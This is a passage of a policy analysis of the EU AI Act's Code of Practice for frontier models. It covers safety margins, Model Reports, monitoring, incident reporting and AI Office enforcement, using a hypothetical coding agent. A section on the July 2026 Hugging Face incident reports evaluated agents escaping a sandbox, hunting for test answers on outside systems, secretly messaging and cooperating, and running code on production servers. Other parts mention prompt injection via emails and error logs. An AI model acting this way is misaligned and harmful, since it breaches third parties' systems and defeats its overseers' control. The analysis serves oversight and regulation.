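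A provider must also decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and METR points out that the Code prescribes no method for this. Checking each risk separately isn't enough. If four independent risks each have a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. A company with an overall limit of 10% couldn't accept all four, even if each was within its own limit of 5%.

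### The safety margin

The provider applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must be appropriate for the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- the safeguards, which people may circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

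Samwald and colleagues give no formula for the size of the margin, but a company can estimate it from its own record. Suppose the model solves half of the hacking challenges that take an expert five hours, which appears to put it well below the eight-hour tier. After each of the company's last three assessments, better scaffolding raised the measured length, by 30%, 50% and 80%. Adding the average increase gives 7.7 hours, just under the tier, while adding the largest gives nine hours, which is over it. The company should choose between the average and the largest before it sees the results, because afterwards it will know which choice permits the release.

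The estimate for the safeguards needs a margin too. All ten testers failed to get past them, but even if the testers were exactly as skilled as the criminals, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If 26% of groups got past the safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be about 1.8 a year rather than 0.87. The agent would then add 1.5 attacks a year to the 0.3 expected without it, which exceeds the company's limit of one. Without the margin, the estimated increase would be 0.57, which is within the limit.

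Published frameworks handle the margin differently. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next assessment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

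Google may also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. But it also lets a provider reduce its safety margin after an inconvenient result, so an assessor should look closely at the reasons for the change.

### When the risk is too high

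Under Measure 4.2, a provider may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if it is foreseeable that they soon won't be, the provider must act before proceeding. Where necessary, it can hold the model back, restrict its release through licences or usage rules, or withdraw or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

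The decision concerns the model, but many of the remedies apply to particular products. The company could release the chat app and delay the coding agent, cap the tokens in a subscription, or offer the agent only to vetted customers. If vetting kept 27 of the 30 groups away from the agent, and 26% of the other three got past the safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.45 a year. The agent would add 0.15, well within the limit. The company would then have to test the vetting, because its case for release would depend on it.

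Google also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that another release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already available. This argument is often correct, and Measure 3.1 invites providers to study what other models can do. But if five companies each release a poorly protected model because the other four have done so, each can describe its own contribution as small even though criminals have all the help they need. Measure 4.1 refers to whether the risks stemming from the provider's own model are acceptable, and a competitor's weak safeguards don't by themselves make those risks acceptable.

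Google can also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, so a provider that relies on them should explain separately why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The outcome may also depend on who makes the decision. Measure 8.1 requires a clear allocation of responsibility for systemic risk. A company can meet this requirement partly by having an executive who doesn't also run research or product development monitor that risk. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI criticises Google's framework for not identifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

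### What the Model Report must contain

The provider explains its decision in the Model Report. Several of the required items concern products, even though the report is about a model.

Measure 7.1 covers how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it. The provider also describes the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. The company could copy its list of versions from the start of its assessment into the report almost unchanged. It would also have to include the system prompts for its chat app and coding agent.

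Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions are most useful when someone can check them. "If the threat landscape changes" could mean anything, whereas the company could list events such as these:

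- It lets the coding agent work unattended overnight.
- A subscription provides more tokens over five days than the testers had.
- Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the coding agent.
- More than three in every hundred customers who pass the vetting turn out to have used false identities.

Any of these would be a reason to reopen the assessment. The company controls the first two, so it can reassess before making the change.

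Products that the company hasn't seen belong mainly under Measure 7.3(1)(b), which requires it to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people would use the model and integrate it into AI systems. For the support agent, it might write:

*We assume that firms give support agents access to customer records and a refund function, and that most firms set a refund limit. We have not seen their instructions. We do not know how many firms let an agent issue refunds without human approval. If most do, our estimate of losses from malicious emails is too low.*

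This passage is useful because it links an unknown fact to the estimate that depends on it. A general statement that "downstream use may vary" would be less useful because it applies to every model.

Under Measure 7.3(1)(d), the provider compares the risk with safeguards to the risk from the fully elicited model. In the hospital scenario, the expected number of attacks a year is 0.87 with safeguards (1.8 with the margin) and 6 from the fully elicited model. The AI Office can see from this large difference that the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards. The provider must also report all relevant test results and describe how scores compare across model versions and test settings. A reader could then see, for example, how much the coding agent's tools add to the model's score.

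The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken compiler affected 15% of runs, the chance of seeing it in at least one of five samples is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. For a fault in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 samples. The provider must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and supply more random samples if the AI Office asks. All of these samples come from evaluations, so if the provider never tested a support agent, they won't include any transcripts of one.

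The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may take up to 15 more business days, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release and describe material changes to the risk landscape, but it can omit the documentation of tests and safeguards. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks while the AI Office has the provider's justification without most of the evidence for it.

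### Records that stay with the company

Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep further documentation for at least ten years after the model's release, in case the AI Office requests it. The documentation includes a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems and how the software components feed into one another, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

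The company can describe its coding agent completely, down to the software that condenses long histories. For the support agent, it may know only the outside firm's name, monthly traffic and advertising. Measure 10.1 doesn't require the company to ask for more, so a provider that never asks has less to write down. That provider should still be at a disadvantage, because it has to explain the uncertainty in its Model Report and allow for it in the safety margin. In practice, the disadvantage depends on how firmly the AI Office questions narrow margins.

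Under Measure 10.2, a provider publishes only summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must contain high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The provider doesn't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

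The list for the summary doesn't include assumptions about integration, although the outside firm is best placed to correct them. If the company published its assumption that most firms set refund limits, a firm without limits would know that the assessment didn't cover its product. There is a good argument that publication is "necessary" here, since the firm can't reduce a risk it believes somebody else has assessed.

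### Wording the claims

The company can do everything the chapter requires and still mislead readers by describing a result too broadly. With some further invented results, its claims might look like this:

| What the company tested | Claim it supports | Assumption it needs | Wording that would overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version trained not to refuse, with the coding agent's tools; a working exploit in 40% of attempts | Without safeguards, the model can write exploits for software like this | The test program is about as hard to attack as the real one | "Criminals would succeed 40% of the time" |
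| Coding agent as shipped; ten testers failed to get an exploit in five days each | Testers with these skills didn't defeat the safeguards in that time | The criminals are no more skilled and have no published jailbreak | "Nobody can use the agent to attack hospitals" |
| 20,000 replayed coding sessions; no files deleted without permission | In sessions like these, the rate is probably below one in 6,700 | Future use resembles the replayed sessions, and the monitor notices every deletion | "The agent doesn't delete files without permission" |
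| Generic support agent with a refund function; it obeyed 12 of 1,000 malicious emails | This set-up obeyed 1.2% of these emails | Real support agents have similar instructions, tools and checks | "Support agents built on our API resist malicious emails" |

The overclaims in the last three rows all leave out the test set-up. The overclaim in the first row treats one step of an attack as the whole attack, although the criminals would still have to get into the hospitals' networks. A careful report would put the version, the set-up and the number of attempts next to each figure, so that a reader in a hurry sees them.

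The support agent's result is the easiest to misuse. A firm with a different set-up, such as an agent that reads attachments or has no refund limit, could get a very different rate. The company may still be tempted to quote the result to customers as a property of "the model", and customers may readily accept it as a test of their own products.

### What signatories have published

Most public documents are frameworks and system cards rather than Model Reports. OpenAI records its assessments in Model Reports and publishes details in system cards or other reports when a model launches. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal obligations in the EU and California.

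The section on harmful manipulation shows how a provider can dispute the value of testing a model at all. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but says its approach to manipulation is still in its early stages. It believes "system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, may be the best way to address many of these risks. The argument is partly convincing, because an influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and persistence, and a provider can detect suspicious patterns of use that no single answer would reveal.

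Even so, manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of it and Measure 4.1 requires tiers for it. OpenAI's public framework contains neither. The full version may contain them, but if it doesn't, OpenAI has a reasonable argument for changing the Code but only a weak argument that it already complies. Monitoring also begins only after release, so it can't provide evidence for the decision to release.

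OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also reflects a mismatch between the two legal regimes. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the AI Act's definition has no such figures. The hospital attack might kill fewer people and cost less, yet still count as a serious disruption of public health. The word "including" means OpenAI's definition could still cover the attack, but a team that treated the figures as a minimum could wrongly drop the scenario.

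The framework barely covers other firms' products. Among the events that could lead it to update a Model Report, OpenAI mentions integrations into "OpenAI's systems", whereas Measure 7.6 refers to integrations into AI systems generally. This is only an example, and OpenAI also mentions changes in the model's use, so it hasn't excluded downstream products. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) lists what the company gives customers and developers, including model documentation, system cards, safety information and usage policies. On its help page, OpenAI tells customers that they are responsible for assessing and meeting their own legal obligations. The outside firm would therefore get information but no assessment of its support agent.

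Google comes closer to the chapter's wording by committing to assess systems that people will probably build with a model. It is less specific about later changes. Google reassesses a new version when it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for release. It checks for this using characteristics such as the model's size and benchmark scores, which might not reflect a new tool attached to an unchanged model. The GovAI reviewer considers the framework an improvement overall but finds parts of it vague, including the difference between "significant" and "severe" CBRN harm. That unclear distinction is a problem under the Code, which requires tiers to be measurable.

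Anthropic, like OpenAI, has separated legal compliance from its voluntary policy. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, has tiers for all four specified risks, including manipulation. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external review, but its thresholds cover fewer risks: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. According to its transparency page, Anthropic publishes reports every three to six months on the risks of its models and its decisions about whether to continue developing and deploying them. It also publishes updates to its system prompts, which helps outsiders reconstruct part of what its app adds to the model.

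Neither xAI nor Mistral appears to have published a comparable framework in 2026. This doesn't show that either has broken the Code, since publication is conditional and the AI Office may have received documents that the public hasn't. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compares eight developers' policies with the Code's measures on release decisions and the allocation of responsibility. It uses xAI's August 2025 framework and leaves out Mistral, and both Google and Anthropic have since replaced the versions it examined. The GovAI review is more recent but covers only Google. Nobody seems to have graded the 2026 frameworks against each measure in the chapter.

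## Monitoring the model in use and reopening the assessment

Before release, the company could only forecast how people would use its coding agent. Suppose it released the agent to vetted customers, estimating that three criminal groups a year would get past the vetting and that the agent would add about 0.15 successful hospital attacks a year. In the first three months, it finds five such groups among its customers, a rate of 20 a year. If each group's chances of success are unchanged, the agent would add about 0.99 attacks a year, barely within the company's limit of one. If the company is finding only half of the groups, the agent would add nearly two attacks a year, and the company's reasons for releasing it would no longer hold.

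Five cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 47 groups a year, but even 6 is twice the forecast.

Evidence from use comes from customers with real aims, so it largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. But by the time it arrives, people may already have been harmed, and it covers only what somebody noticed.

### What the provider has to monitor

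Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires monitoring that can inform decisions about whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A signatory that provides or deploys AI systems containing its own model must monitor the model as part of those systems. This covers the company's chat app and coding agent, and probably the agent its own staff use.

For monitoring the model in other firms' products, the measure lists only example methods, which the provider must "take into account". They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, support for outside research, and checking public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use. A provider may decide against any one of them, as long as its overall monitoring is appropriate.

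Some of these methods work badly for the outside firm's support agent. A customer who gets a strange refund decision will complain to the shop and probably doesn't know which company made the model, so a reporting form on the model provider's website won't reach them. The provider would do better to ask the firm to pass on certain complaints, such as those about the agent following instructions in an email.

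### What the provider can see

How much the company can observe depends mainly on whose servers run the model and who has the contract with the user. The table shows the usual position, though contracts vary.

| Route to the model | What the company can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app or coding agent | Conversations, tool use, blocked requests, the account's history | What people do with the results elsewhere |
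| An API customer's product | The text sent to and from the model, and which customer sent it | Who the end user is, whether a person approved an action, what the action did |
| A cloud company that resells the model | Total usage, and whatever else the contract provides | Most conversations, and often the customers' names |
| Downloaded weights | Public traces, such as modified copies, forum posts and malware | Nearly all individual use |

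If the support agent issues a refund of €5,000 while using the model through the API, the model's request and the reply "refund issued" both pass through the company's servers as text. The company can't tell from this text whether the money left the firm's account, or whether €5,000 was a mistake.

Privacy law and contracts further restrict what the provider can see. The support agent's conversations contain names, addresses and perhaps medical details, and EU data protection law limits how much personal data a company may collect and how long it may keep it. Some business customers also buy access on the condition that the provider stores none of their text.

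Measure 3.5 therefore suggests privacy-preserving logging and the analysis of metadata, which is information about a conversation other than its content. For example, software can sort conversations into topics and show staff only the totals. It might also hide any topic with fewer than 50 accounts to protect individuals. This can show that many customers use the coding agent to manage databases, but it would hide the five criminal groups. To find them, the company also needs a rule that lets trained staff read a conversation when a filter or another strong signal has flagged it.

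### Continuing access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, the company must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the model after release so they can help find problems, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The evaluators get the version on the market that is most capable with regard to that risk, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought where available.

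The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train models on their test runs without express permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Its disclosure procedure normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after the company learns of it.

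These evaluators can try attacks that didn't exist at launch, and they have no release deadline. But the Code sets no number for "adequate", and the access covers only versions of the model. The coding agent counts as a version because of its tools, so evaluators of hacking risk have a good case for getting access to it with those tools. They have no such claim to the support agent, because only the outside firm can grant access to it.

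### What reopens the assessment

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Measure 7.6 gives examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in the report as invalidating its case has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more inference compute.
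- Its use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have undermined the external validity of the tests, improved testing methods or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially wrong.

A company may have to reopen its assessment even if the model has not changed. If researchers showed that models behave better on simulated servers than on real ones, the company would have to reconsider every result from a simulated server. A near miss at a competitor can also be a reason to reopen the assessment if the two models are similar.

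When a provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for the update. The AI Office gets access to an updated report within five business days after the provider confirms it, so the Office may first read about a change after customers have begun using it.

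Under this timing, the same product feature can trigger an assessment earlier or later depending on who builds it. If the company gives its agent a new tool, the assessment comes before the change. If an API customer connects the same tool to the same weights, the company has made no deliberate change, and its duty begins only when it has grounds to think that integrations have changed materially. By then the tool may have been in use for months.

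Providers must also update the report at least every six months for a model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. An older, cheaper model can fall outside the six-month rule even if most support agents run on it. The provider then has only the general duty to respond to new grounds, which makes monitoring more important for such a model.

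### The coding agent gets access to servers

Suppose the coding agent has run commands only in its own workspace, and the company now wants it to run them on customers' servers to repair crashed websites at night. The weights stay the same, but the agent gains both a new tool and a new integration. Because the company is making this change deliberately, it has to reassess before launch, though it can keep any earlier finding that still applies.

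| Earlier finding | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The version trained not to refuse wrote an exploit in 40% of attempts | Yes, as a minimum | The weights are the same, and the new access could add abilities |
| Ten testers failed to get an exploit from the shipped agent | No | Attackers have new excuses for their requests, and text on a server is a new way to reach the model |
| The agent deleted no files without permission in 20,000 replayed sessions | Only for work in its own workspace | None of the sessions involved a live server |
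| A generic support agent obeyed 1.2% of malicious emails | Yes | Its weights, instructions and tools are the same |
| The agent adds about 0.15 hospital attacks a year | No | Server access may help with later steps of an attack, and the vetting has already let in more groups than forecast |

If the company trained the model further to use the new tool, the weights would also change, and the company would have to recheck even the findings marked "yes".

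The company also needs new scenarios. An outsider could plant an instruction in a website's error log, which the agent reads while looking for a fault. A criminal who takes over a customer's account could use the agent on all of that customer's servers. If an update caused the agent to misread a common database setting, thousands of firms could lose data at once.

If the company expects 50,000 server sessions a day and wants evidence from testing alone that fewer than one a day will destroy data, it needs about 150,000 realistic runs without a failure, which would be expensive. It could instead make the agent ask for approval and take a backup before any destructive command. It would then have to test those safeguards, including whether tired administrators read the requests or simply approve them all.

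A gradual launch also helps, but releasing the feature to the first outside customers already counts as putting it on the market, so that release can't replace the assessment. The company's own staff could try the feature on its servers earlier, provided the company has judged the risk of that use acceptable.

### Reporting serious incidents

If the agent causes serious harm, Commitment 9 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

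| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider must report a harm if its model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly, or if the provider suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The deadline runs from when the provider learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. An attack that locks hospital records could fit several categories of harm with different deadlines, and it may be unclear in the first two days whether the damage is irreversible, so the provider should work to the shortest deadline that might apply.

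The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its role, and the provider's response and recommendations. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider sends further reports at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring. The provider keeps its records for at least five years. The Commission has published a reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

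Signatories have agreed to the deadline in the five-day row even for cybersecurity breaches that might not be serious incidents under the Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes serious harm to property but doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches as such. A break-in that only copies source code might therefore not qualify unless it counts as serious harm to property.

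### Why a harm is hard to trace

Suppose the agent runs a command on a server at a clinic's software supplier, and appointments disappear. The company may have the model's output, the text it was reading and a record of which version was running. The supplier has the server's logs, the permissions it gave the agent and the name of any employee who approved the command. The clinic knows which patients missed treatment. Without the supplier's records, the company can't tell whether the model chose a bad command, followed a planted instruction or ran a sensible command on a misconfigured server.

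The most important evidence may also be gone before anyone looks for it, for example if the company deletes conversations after 30 days and the clinic notices the missing appointments after 45. In recital (j), Samwald and colleagues give this kind of loss as the reason for collecting information before an incident. Measure 9.1 requires providers to review sources such as police reports, news and incident databases, and to tell downstream firms and users about any direct reporting channels. The measure doesn't entitle the provider to a customer's server logs, and a provider that lacks some of the required information records that in its report.

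The company could put the missing right into its contracts by having customers who want server access for the agent agree to keep command logs for, say, six months and share the relevant ones after an incident. This is easier to arrange for its own product than for the thousands built on its API. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and the organisations that use the systems, and that disclosure duties don't adequately solve the problem of divided responsibility.

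A parallel reporting duty for downstream firms would only partly help. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, as the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* explains, but an ordinary support agent isn't high-risk. The high-risk rules have also been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, which has probably delayed these reports.

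### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test inside OpenAI, so no customer's product was involved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models escaping an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation and looking for the answers on other organisations' systems. An internal-only research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and began to cooperate. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

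OpenAI's tests measured what the models could do and gave much less information about what they would do when stuck. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the production filters to estimate the models' maximum hacking ability. It had tested the isolated environment, but the models found flaws in it that nobody knew about. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in this evaluation.

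Task difficulty and compute both mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning, which gave them time to turn to riskier methods. This is a good reason to reassess propensities as well as capabilities when a product's compute limit rises.

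Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during this evaluation. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This is strong evidence that the behaviour of bare weights can be a poor guide to how a product behaves. It also means that a good record in ChatGPT would have been little help in judging the risk inside OpenAI. A hundredfold drop doesn't establish that the product is safe, either. If the model had attacked infrastructure in 5% of the original runs, it would still do so in one run in 2,000. API customers can't assume they would get the same reduction, because they supply their own prompts and software.

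Monitoring did produce warnings. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. Constantin reports that an alert followed on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI's security team began responding to an outage that the agents had caused, but the people in charge didn't know how significant the other team's observations were, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system as of August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible but made in hindsight, and the June alert shows that a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

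Tracing the attack also took time, even though the model's developer had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

### What OpenAI reported

Commission officials said that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public, as had Anthropic, whose models had entered three companies' systems during tests (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's five-day limit ran until 25 July, so a notice before the announcement was in time. The officials didn't say whether that notice contained everything required in a first report. The sightings in May were of an escape from a test environment, not a break-in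 at Hugging Face, so they probably didn't trigger the five-day limit. However, they look like the near misses that are grounds for reopening an assessment under Measure 7.6.

Commentators dispute whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. Constantin suggests that the EU's rules may not cover it, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from tests. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol makes the case for reporting easier than it would be for an incident involving only an unreleased model.

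Incident reporting has been uneven since then. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it had received a report from OpenAI about a May incident in which thousands of agents allegedly took control of a German website. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

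The provider writes its own analysis of causes in a serious-incident report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. OpenAI agreed to one voluntarily. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise.

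Investigators can read many transcripts in six days, but they cannot establish why training produced the behaviour in that time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to remove parts of the data and measure the effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office asked both companies for more information in October after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

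## How the AI Office checks the evidence and who answers for the finished product

The company has chosen its own scenarios, run most of its own tests and judged the results. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to check that work and act on what it finds. But another firm built the support agent, so the AI Office's powers over models don't determine who has to examine that agent.

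### Four powers over models

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists the main powers by article of the AI Act. In the hospital scenario, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, might use them like this:

| Article | Power | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for every transcript of the hospital test, not just the five samples in the Model Report |
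| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access to it | Rerun the test on the version trained not to refuse |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Keep the coding agent's version of the model off the EU market until the company improves its vetting |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million |

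The €15 million limit applies only to providers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for denying access to a model. Before it orders measures under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding.

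The AI Office's most useful power for checking evidence is its power to evaluate the model itself. Suppose the company reports that the model wrote an exploit in 40% of attempts, and the AI Office makes 50 attempts with the same set-up. If the reported rate is accurate, the AI Office would usually see between 13 and 27 successes. If it then improved the tools and got 35, it would have good reason to think that the company's tests had not brought out the model's full ability.

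On 20 July 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, including rules on access to models through APIs, according to the law firm Sorainen. For the hospital test, the AI Office would also need access to the version trained not to refuse, which an ordinary API account doesn't provide.

If the Commission recalled the company's model, the outside firm's support agent would stop working too, even if nobody had found fault with the agent. Restricting a single version of the model would do less damage to products that don't contribute to the risk. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises developers to build their software so they can switch models easily.

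### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Some questions covered safety and security, and others covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

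In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The questions about use are the most relevant to products, because a provider that can't describe how its customers use a model will struggle to show that its tests resembled that use.

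The August requests may not have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best-known incidents. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to firms not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission didn't disclose whether either company had received one. Both received requests in October.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson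 told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence in the Act's exemption for research and testing before release, because both sets of break-ins happened during tests. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase is a poor fit for an agent that escapes from a laboratory, since nobody meant to test it outside. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that approach some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption also offers little protection for a model that customers already use. A case about laboratory tests is unlikely to clarify who must test a support agent.

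### Who can do the checking

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Suppose that evaluating a model for one risk takes five people 20 business days, the Code's example period. If each member of the unit works 220 days a year, the unit could complete about 79 such evaluations a year. That would cover the four specified risks for about 20 models if staff did no other work and no model needed a second evaluation. The unit could not come close to testing the thousands of products built on those models.

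The nonprofit Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate. It recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

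The AI Office can discourage bad testing without repeating every test. If it reran one test in ten at random, a provider that had weakened five tests would face a 41% chance that at least one of them would be rerun (1 − 0.9⁵). Random checks would work best if the provider couldn't predict which risks or versions the AI Office would choose.

Outside experts add some capacity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. His work includes supporting model testing. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. ENISA is well placed to examine cyber offence but is a less obvious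 choice for testing manipulation or biological risks.

### Which authority supervises which product

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising products. They entered into force on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The official text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Article 75(1) so that the AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if their providers belong to the same undertaking, such as a parent company and its subsidiary. The reasons given in Recital 31 are the need for coherence and the reach of such systems.

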